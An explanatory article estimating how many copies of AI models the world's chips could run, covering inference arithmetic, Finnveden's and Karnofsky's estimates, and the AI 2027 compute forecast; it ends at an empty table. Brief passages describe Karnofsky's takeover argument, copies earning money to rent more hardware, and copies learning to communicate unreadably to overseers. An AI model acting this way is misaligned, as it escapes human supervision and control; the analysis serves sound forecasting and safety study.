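# How AI capability is spread across many copies and networks of AI systems

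## What does it mean for capability to be spread across many copies?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. The company that owns the file can load it onto thousands of machines at once, and each machine then has everything the model learned in training. The same weights may be used at the same time for a payroll program, a lease, a physics problem and hundreds of thousands of other unrelated jobs. What AI can do in the world depends on all these running sessions as well as on how good the model is.

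Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Two copies of the same model have identical weights and differ only in their task and their context, which is the text each is processing.

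An agent is a copy that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents that divide a task and share results form an agent team, which companies and the press often call a swarm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that writes a financial report. A lead agent hands out the work. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts revenue figures from the filings, and a third runs code to find the trends. The lead agent then writes the summary.

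### Copying is cheap and running is expensive

Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model that anyone may download. It has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary portable hard drive and take no longer to copy than any other file of that size. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of how well different chips serve AI agents, found that Kimi K3 does not fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips.

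To produce one token, a chip reads the weights from its memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the number of sessions it serves together. The reading time, on the left, does not depend on b, because one pass through the weights serves all the sessions. Adding sessions therefore adds no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at b = p × C ÷ 2B. For example, Meta's small Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, and an Nvidia H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes and does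 about 990 trillion operations a second. One pass takes about 5 milliseconds, and the chip can serve nearly 300 sessions in that time, each at about 200 tokens a second. The word "copy" is therefore slightly misleading, since hundreds of copies can share a single loaded set of weights.

Agents need more memory than this because they carry long contexts, and the chip has to store intermediate results for every context in the same fast memory as the weights. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips ran 384 sessions at once and had room for about 43 million tokens of context, or some 110,000 per session. On the B200, which has a third less memory, the room for context fell by about half, presumably because the weights take up the same space on either chip. The comparable B200 test ran 196 sessions.

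The benchmark uses more than 1,000 chips of various kinds, which together draw about 2 megawatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 384 sessions would draw about 40 watts each. This estimate is crude because the newest chips use more power than the average.

### Four quantities

Four things describe how capability is distributed: how many copies run, how strong each one is, how fast each one works, and who controls them. Strength here means how difficult a task a copy can finish alone, given enough time. Speed is how many tokens it produces per second.

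Companies already sell a model's speed separately from its strength. Anthropic's *Fast mode* produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, without changing what the model can do, at a higher price per token. For Claude Opus 5.5, the fast price is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

In Erdil's model, generating tokens faster costs more per token. A provider can split the weights among more chips so that each has less to read, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and those exchanges take longer as the group grows. Past a certain size, adding another chip slows generation, so a customer can't get more speed by paying more. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, for large groups of chips, the fastest setup costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

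The same hardware can therefore support very different populations of copies. In the invented example below, a data centre can run a large model or a small one that costs a tenth as much per token. Running the large model at 2.5 times its normal speed doubles the cost per token, and running it at half its normal speed cuts the cost by a fifth.

| Use of the same data centre | Copies | Longest job a copy usually finishes alone | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
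|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, fast | 2,000 | two days of human work | 125 | 250,000 |
| Large model, normal | 10,000 | two days of human work | 50 | 500,000 |
| Large model, slow | 25,000 | two days of human work | 25 | 625,000 |
| Small model, normal | 100,000 | two hours of human work | 50 | 5,000,000 |

The small model produces ten times as much text as the large one at normal speed. That is a big advantage if the work consists of a million two-hour jobs, but all 100,000 copies may fail at a single two-day job that nobody knows how to break up.

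The table leaves out control because the hardware doesn't determine who has it. One company could put all 10,000 copies of the large model on a single research project, or rent them to 10,000 separate customers. Control may also be divided, with one party holding the weights, another owning the chips and a third giving the instructions. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people typically run on their own computers and that uses bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek to carry out tasks. The owner of the computer decides what the agent works on, but if the bigger model is closed, the company that runs it can cut off the agent's access. No company can do this if the model is open-weight and runs on the user's own hardware.

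AI chips are geographically concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. These figures show where the chips are, but they only loosely indicate who directs the copies running on them.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

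The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and people still use it in debates. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals.

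These forms correspond to three of the four quantities: the speed form to speed, the collective form to number, and the quality form to strength. Who controls the system is a separate matter.

Bostrom thought that any one form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a large enough collective could, for instance, design a better mind. He described the forms as having the same indirect reach but different direct reach, which is what each can do without first building something else. Whether a million copies can substitute for a stronger model therefore depends partly on whether they would need a month or ten years to invent one.

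In *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace judged a collective of minds less effective than a single sped-up mind. A collective has to divide the task into parts that can run in parallel, it loses effort to communication, and none of its members works as fast as a sped-up mind would. Someone who searches the internet at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups can combine different knowledge and approaches, but Grace doubted that this matters much, because one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This advantage looks even weaker for copies of a single model, since they all start with the same knowledge.

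Human history should offer evidence of what more minds of the same quality can do, but the readers who discussed Grace's guide disagreed about how to interpret it. Phil Goetz had counted significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Goetz guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so that total output had stayed flat, and blamed organisation, because a field can only read and absorb so much. A researcher who worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments had already been done. The first graphene paper needed a flake of the material and a few wires, but within a few years a publishable result needed a stack of several perfect layers with wires in exact positions. Goetz's account also seems to imply that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up today's pace, which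 the researcher doubted. Another participant pointed out that both explanations fit the observed facts. That seems right, so the record of human science cannot settle what a million extra minds would add.

The argument returned once language models could be run as many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post by devrandom, argued that a million copies of a human-level model would probably amount to a collective superintelligence as soon as training ended. One commenter asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as a GPT-7, and answered that so far it did not. The gains from combining copies were small and depended on hand-built procedures. That was a fair description of models in early 2024, but models have since become far better at long tasks and at working in teams. The answer may have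 changed, and experiments can now test whether it has.

### How copies differ from human workers

A firm can start a thousand copies of a model within seconds, all with the same training, whereas a thousand accountants would each have a different education. The firm doesn't have to recruit the copies or give them general training, but it does have to brief them. A new copy can do accounting, but it has no information about a particular client or about what another copy found an hour ago unless someone puts that information in its context.

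Copies can also share what they learn in a way that humans cannot. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new material) and then send the changed weights to every machine that runs it. One reader of devrandom's post suggested that millions of copies might each occasionally send a hard or novel case to a central training cluster, which would keep sending out small updates so that no copy was more than hours out of date. Another reader objected that fine-tuning on one task tends to degrade performance on others, and that a population of specialists would do better than a million generalists. The reply was that specialists could still share updates within their own family. Both points seem sound, and together they suggest that copies are more likely to form a handful of large families than one uniform population.

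Starting and stopping copies also takes few resources. An agent can launch several helpers for a few minutes of work and then end them, so nobody has to keep them busy between tasks. A paused session needs no computation, only storage for its context, which engineers can move to slower, cheaper memory until the work resumes.

Copies may find it easier to work together, too. Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons: digital agents exchange information at very high bandwidth, one coordinator can in principle deal with every member directly, which removes layers of management, and agents built on one base model are less likely to pull in different directions. (The same paper is mainly about the possibility of patchwork AGI, general capability that arises from a network of agents, none of which is general on its own.)

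But copies of a model share its weaknesses, even though their outputs vary with context and some randomness in word choice. If a model misreads a certain kind of contract, a thousand copies will tend to misread it, and a copy that checks another's work may well approve the error. Researchers call mistakes that several copies or models make on the same questions "correlated errors". Readers of devrandom's post raised the problem at once, and one compared the population to 1.6 million identical twins who "might all share certain weaknesses or blind spots". Members of a human profession also share prejudices, but their training is more varied.

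### A count of agents has no fixed unit

Headlines about millions or billions of agents can be misleading, because "one agent" can mean very different amounts of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) observes that most AI tools answer an instruction and then spend most of their time waiting for the next one. A company may count an assistant that someone opens twice a day as an active agent, even though it uses almost no hardware.

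At the other extreme, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session. Such an agent works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. The paper's estimated 1.9 billion agents on a cheap model therefore work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. This comparison doesn't account for how fast the agents work or how good the results are.

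Quilici and colleagues found that a real coding session launches bursts of short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context. Counting by session gives one agent, while counting by context might give a dozen, most of which last only a few minutes.

Counting tokens instead is also misleading, because agents can use most of their tokens rereading text. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, but the agents were mostly rereading what they had already seen. The AgentX recordings also show far more input than output. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, and the median reply was 413 tokens long.

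MIT Media Lab's *The invisible economy* notes that a census can count the 50,000 software engineers in North Carolina, but nobody yet has comparable data on how many coding agents work alongside them. For now, a count of agents means little unless it also specifies which model they run on, how fast they run and how many hours they work.

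## Why does training one model leave enough hardware to run a great many copies?

A developer that has just trained a model still has the chips that trained it. Training uses thousands of chips for months, but a running session needs only a small share of one server, so the same chips can run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends. A short calculation gives the number without requiring the model's size.

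### From training tokens to copies

Running a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. Training on a token begins with the same pass through the weights, in which the model predicts the token. A second pass then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4N operations more. Training on one token therefore costs about 6N operations, as much as generating three. If a developer trains on D tokens over T seconds, then:

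operations to train the model = 6 × N × D

operations the chips do per second = 6 × N × D ÷ T

tokens the same chips can generate per second = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T

copies, at r tokens per second each = 3 × D ÷ (T × r)

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If that took 10 million seconds, a little under four months, the chips processed about 1.5 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same chips could then generate about 4.5 million tokens a second, enough to run 450,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

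Ten tokens a second is a generous guess at how fast a person thinks in words. An average person types about 1.2 tokens a second and reads about 5. The same chips could run nearly 4 million copies at typing speed or 90,000 at 50 tokens a second, producing the same total amount of text in each case.

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. With ten times the weights and the same 15 trillion tokens, a four-month training run would need ten times as many chips, and each copy would use ten times as much chip capacity. Many current models use only some of their weights on each token. For these models, N is the number of weights used per token, and it still cancels.

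In practice, developers give larger models more data. DeepMind's work on its 2022 model Chinchilla produced a rule of thumb that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The table applies that rule to three invented models, each trained for 10 million seconds.

| Weights | Training tokens | Operations to train | Tokens per second afterwards | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
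|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 million | 600,000 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | 60 million | 6 million |

The number of copies rises down the table because each model needs a training cluster (a group of linked chips) 100 times as powerful as the one before, but takes only ten times as much computation per token to run. On a fixed set of chips, a larger model still means fewer copies.

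The argument therefore depends on training needing a lot of data. A method that learned as much from a hundredth of the text would need a far smaller cluster, which could run only a hundredth as many copies. Such a method may well exist, since people learn language from far fewer words than any large model. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* partly answers this by pointing out that children also learn through their eyes. At 10 megabits a second for 20 years, a child takes in about 25 times as much raw data as Llama 3's training text contained, though it is unclear how much of that data the child needs.

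### Finnveden's argument

The fullest version of the argument is Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Finnveden, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted a minimum number of copies that would hold for any model the world could afford to train.

Finnveden estimated that the world's AI chips could perform 4 × 10^21 operations per second and assumed that people would want to use at least a quarter of them to run human-level AI, if they had it. Training on that quarter for a year, under the Chinchilla rule, would produce a model with about 11 trillion weights. Running a model usually takes 2 operations per weight for each token, but Finnveden assumed 4 because chips in practice reach only about half their rated speed. The same quarter could therefore generate 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams of 50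 tokens a second.

This is a minimum because the number applies whether the training run is large or small. A larger run leaves behind a cluster that can run more copies, while a smaller run uses only a small part of the world's chips, so people can run the model on the rest. The minimum also rises slowly as the world builds more chips. On Finnveden's assumptions, ten times the chips gives about three times the tokens per second.

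Finnveden then compared this output with that of human AI researchers. Suppose there are 20,000 of them (an invented figure). They do 20,000 seconds of thinking every second, while the chips produce 23 million tokens. The AI systems would match the researchers' total output once an average token was worth about a thousandth of a second of a researcher's thinking. So AI should start to contribute more than people while each piece of its thinking is still well below expert standard. Its strength would come from reasoning in long chains, splitting work into small parts, and generating many candidate solutions and picking the best.

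Finnveden acknowledged that this assumes greater numbers or speed can make up for lower intelligence. If they can't, people would do nearly all the research until the models improved enough, and AI would then overtake them by a wide margin. AI might also automate one task after another, doing each as well as a person from the start, in which case large numbers of mediocre thinkers would never matter much.

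Finnveden hoped this situation would make AI easier to supervise, because a person could follow each small step. That seemed less likely if developers trained groups of copies together on their final results, since the copies might then learn to communicate in ways people couldn't read.

Models that reason at length arrived after Finnveden wrote the post. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both announced in late 2024, generate a long train of thought before they answer, and more thought often gives a better answer. One reviewer of the post pointed out that extra computation could therefore improve the quality of a model's thinking as well as increase the amount. Finnveden replied that the post had included long trains of mediocre steps, but conceded that "many mediocre or specialized AIs" might be a misleading name for them. Finnveden also thought that o3's training had probably weakened the case for hope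 about supervision, since developers seemed to be training models on the results of long reasoning after all, but still saw hope that people could read the reasoning.

### Other estimates

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives an earlier and much larger number. Karnofsky argued that AI systems of merely human ability could overpower humanity through their numbers. He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The estimate assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. Whoever trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

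The formula above shows why this figure is so far from 450,000. At 10 tokens a second, 10^14 operations a second would run a model with 5 trillion weights. Training that model with 10^30 operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, over 2,000 times what Llama 3 had. Cotra's report allowed that human-level AI might take an extremely large amount of computation to train, and the more computation training takes, the more copies the hardware can run.

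Estimates based on actual language models were lower. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, assumed that GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights and took 115 days to train, and estimated that 300,000 copies could run at 10 tokens a second. If each later generation had ten times the weights and ten times the data, Davidson's estimate rose to 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), a post on Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog *Planned Obsolescence*, said that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times.

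A "compute overhang" exists when the hardware to run many powerful AI systems is in place before anyone has the software. The 2024 post of that name calculated the overhang from the hardware in a Meta training cluster. The cluster had about 24,000 H100 chips, and each could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies.

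That number is probably too high for a frontier model. The formula gives the same answer only if training took about 11 days, which is plausible for a model of that size on such a large cluster. But Meta was also training a model with about 400 billion weights, which takes nearly six times as much compute per token to run, so the same cluster could run only about 200,000 copies of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't derive the figure of millions, noting only that it matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

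The figures look reasonable. If human speed is 5 tokens a second, a million copies at ten times that speed need to produce 50 million tokens a second. That takes about as much hardware as training the model on 170 trillion tokens in four months, which is close to the figure for the largest model in the table above. Several million copies, or a speed nearer 100 times human, would take much more. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine the country as 50 million people, but that figure is part of the analogy and doesn't come from a calculation. The number of copies is the safer part of the phrase, since a cluster can run a million copies of a mediocre model just as easily.

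### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip generating text often runs short of memory first. In training, a chip can process a long stretch of text in one pass, but in generation it produces one token at a time for each session, and for each token it has to read back what it has stored about the whole context. In 2024, one user running Llama 3 70B on eight H100 chips with standard software got about 100,000 tokens a second when processing input and perhaps 3,200 when generating text after long prompts. At that generation speed, the number of copies on Meta's cluster would fall from 1.2 million to 240,000.

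Long contexts have since become normal. Quilici and colleagues report that agents working through many steps now account for most of the traffic on commercial servers. In their recordings, the servers had already processed more than 95% of the input and could reuse the stored results. Reusing these results saves arithmetic, but storing them takes up memory.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) by Jason Li of Epoch AI. Li measured the capacity to run agents with an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Developers can also fit more copies on the same hardware by storing weights less precisely or by training a smaller model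 to imitate a larger one.

Reinforcement learning increases the number of copies that the training hardware can run. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to generate each token before it can learn from it, so each token takes about 8N operations instead of 6N, which is enough to generate four tokens. Training on R such tokens on top of the original D raises the number of copies to (3D + 4R) ÷ (T × r). If R equals D, the number rises from 450,000 to about 1.05 million.

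This holds only if the developer builds a cluster large enough to do the extra work in the same four months. If the same cluster trains for longer, the number of copies stays at 450,000. Reinforcement learning probably also gives developers a reason to keep models small, since they have to generate so much text during training. The same hardware can run more copies of a smaller model.

But reinforcement learning also produces models that think for a long time, which can greatly shrink the effective workforce. If a copy needs 100 times as many tokens as a person would for the same job, 450,000 copies do the work of 4,500 people. For long tasks, the number of jobs finished per day is therefore a better measure than the number of copies. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with a small token budget and 87.5% with about 170 times as many tokens. A reader of Finnveden's post cited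 a system for repairing software that used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair. At 4.5 million tokens a second, the example cluster could finish about 150,000 such repairs a day.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that once a model is trained, its developer needs the chips to train the next one. It estimates, very roughly, that a lab uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If the example cluster is the 30%, the customers' share could run 900,000 copies while training continued, but the customers would decide what those copies did. If the lab instead used its entire experimental share to run copies for its own research, it would get only 150,000, and they would have no chips left to run experiments on. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a lab can immediately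 put its whole training cluster to work on research, but it hardly affects the total number of copies.

A developer can also use chips that it didn't train on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) finds that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading labs, although the labs' share is growing. Karnofsky pointed out that copies able to do skilled work could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Forecasts that include hardware beyond a single training cluster therefore give higher numbers of copies. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run at once on all the chip memory shipped through 2027.

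## How many agents could the world's chips run, and how fast is the number growing?

Memory limits how many AI chips the world can build. Chips that run large models need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and they can't keep up with demand. A forecast of HBM shipments is therefore a rough forecast of how many AI chips can be built and how many agents those chips could run.

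### From memory shipments to agents

Jason Li took this route to the figure of 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents, in Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026). As Li and Bye summarise it, the calculation has two steps:

GB300-equivalent chips = HBM shipped from 2025 through 2027 ÷ HBM per GB300

agents running at once = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

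The GB300 is a recent Nvidia chip with about 288 gigabytes of HBM. The number of agents per chip is harder to estimate. Anyone with the hardware can measure it for open-weight models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, replays recorded coding sessions on a server to find the largest number of agents the server can run before they write too slowly or take too long to start. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which is presumably why Li also used the cost of an hour of agent work.

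The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a less demanding model. The AgentX tests by Quilici and colleagues ran 48 DeepSeek sessions per B300 chip. As a rough check, if a GB300 could also run 48, 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million chips. Spread across that many chips, the range for frontier models works out to roughly one to four agents per chip.

An agent that runs nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, by Li and Bye's rounded figures. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

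### Why fewer agents would be at work

These figures describe what the chips could do if they all ran agents all the time. But chips need buildings and electricity, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could delay the use of some of them. Developers will also use many of the chips to train new models and run experiments. To estimate what the agents might earn, Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier count falls to between 7 and 34 million agents.

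Many of those agents would also be idle at night and on weekends. If customers used them only during a 40-hour working week, the factor of 4.2 would disappear, and each agent would supply the hours of one employee. Providers can fill some of the idle time by selling off-peak hours at a discount for work that can wait.

An hour of agent work isn't worth the same as an hour of human work, either. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall ranking of models.

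Agents can work faster than people, so counting them can underestimate how much work they can do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated 6.8 million digital employees in March 2026, but also that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. Agents lose this advantage when they have to click through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, the best agent at the time succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A million agents might therefore replace tens of millions of people at drafting reports, but fewer than a million at filling in forms on old software.

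### Counting by tokens or by brains

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's hardware could do, rather than how many sessions it could run. Counting only tasks that AI could already perform, it estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The calculation begins with OpenAI's chips. Researchers often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each of which does as much arithmetic as one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them to run models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so this hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage fell toward the lower end of that range. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus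 a quarter more for companies using the model through their own software, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then converted these tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. People think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. The second uses tests by the evaluator METR, in which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which would give OpenAI 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million draws on both conversions.

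An older method ignores tokens and divides the hardware's operations per second by the brain's. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The gap reaches several hundred times when compared with the 80 million workers from the thinking-speed conversion. Part of the gap also arises because the simulated brains run all day, while the digital workers are counted in eight-hour days.

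Most of the disagreement is about how much arithmetic a thought requires. At 380 words a minute, GPT-5 would do roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, 200 to 1,000 times fewer than the figure used here for the brain. The brain method assumes that a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. It also depends on a very uncertain estimate of how many operations a second the brain does. Karnofsky's calculation used 10^14, which would raise the estimate here from 100,000 workers to a million.

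The token method seems better for tasks that models can already do, because it starts from what the models actually use. Neither method helps much with tasks they can't do yet, since a future model might need far more computation per token, or far more tokens, to do them. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the number of copies matters. If human-level AI is so expensive that only a few copies can run, the world will look almost the same just after it arrives, but if hundreds of millions can run, the change will be sudden and felt everywhere.

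Epoch's two estimates don't show how fast the number of agents grew between 2025 and 2026. The 7 million figure is for one company's existing chips and adjusts for how much work each token does. The figure of 33 to 171 million is for three years of worldwide chip production and makes no such adjustment.

### Trading copies for speed

Whoever runs the chips can also choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, published in April 2025, works through this choice for 1,000 hypothetical chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second from it. The model they run has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

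To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the whole model onto every chip and fills the remaining memory with contexts. Dean sets some memory aside for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for contexts, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the contexts, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

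To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten sessions on each group. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second and need to read 5.3 terabytes per token, so each session gets about 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy now runs 30 times faster, but there are only 1,000 copies, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

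Dean expected the company to settle somewhere in between. In the forecast's detailed table, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027. By the end of the year it runs 600,000 at 430 tokens a second, because it has more chips and better algorithms have cut the model to 2 trillion weights. The forecast's summary gives the better-known figure of a million copies at 500 words a second, or 50 times human thinking speed. That is about two and a half times as much text in total as the table's year-end figures imply. The summary assumes that people think at 10 words a second. By Epoch's slower estimate of human thinking, the table's 430 tokens a second would be about 50 times human speed.

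The table's 600,000 copies would generate about 260 million tokens a second, only slightly more than the 220 million or so that OpenAI's models were already generating in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The forecast is extraordinary because of how capable each copy is supposed to be, and because all the copies would be working on AI research.

### How the AI 2027 assumptions have fared

The number of AI chips has been fairly close to Dean's forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and The Decoder (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI's count had reached 15 million. For the leading company, which the forecast assumes is OpenAI, Dean projected an average of 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million, which is between those two averages.

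Spending is also in line with Dean's forecast, which put the leading company's 2026 computing costs at $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Josh You of Epoch AI.

The forecast's assumption about context length has held up less well. An average of 20,000 tokens was reasonable for early 2025, but the median request in the AgentX recordings had 88,000 tokens of input. Contexts that long would reduce the 440,000 slow copies to about 100,000. But Dean allowed more than a megabyte of memory for each token of context, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 2026, compresses this to about 35 kilobytes. Kimi is much smaller than the forecast's hypothetical model, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement, but compression could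 easily make up for the longer contexts.

The assumptions about ability matter most, and events in 2027 have yet to test them. In the scenario, the copies are superhuman programmers in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of the year, even as the model shrinks to a fifth of its size. Dean says this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

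### How fast the supply is growing

The capacity to run agents is growing faster than the number of chips. Li measured a 4.6-fold rise in this capacity over a year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. Capacity for arithmetic rose 2.6-fold and took nearly nine months to double.

Growth in chip production has slowed since the boom of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would be expensive.

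All of these growth rates are estimates. For example, to work out how much memory bandwidth has shipped, Epoch AI has to guess how Nvidia's sales divided between the H100 and the H200, which have different memory but appear together in the company's accounts.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Kimi K2.6 could process if it ran on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. They sit in racks of 72. Each rack reads users' input, which mostly occupies the processors, and writes the output, which mostly occupies the memory. A rack can do both at once for different users, so the slower task limits its throughput.

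With 8,000 tokens of input per request, a GB200 rack's total output rises as users are added, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, the processors are full, and each extra user only slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the processors are full at about 130 users. Epoch AI compared these calculations with 111 real test runs and found them too optimistic, so it lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack on short requests from more than 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

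The table gives the results for all the racks together. The last column divides the output by 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
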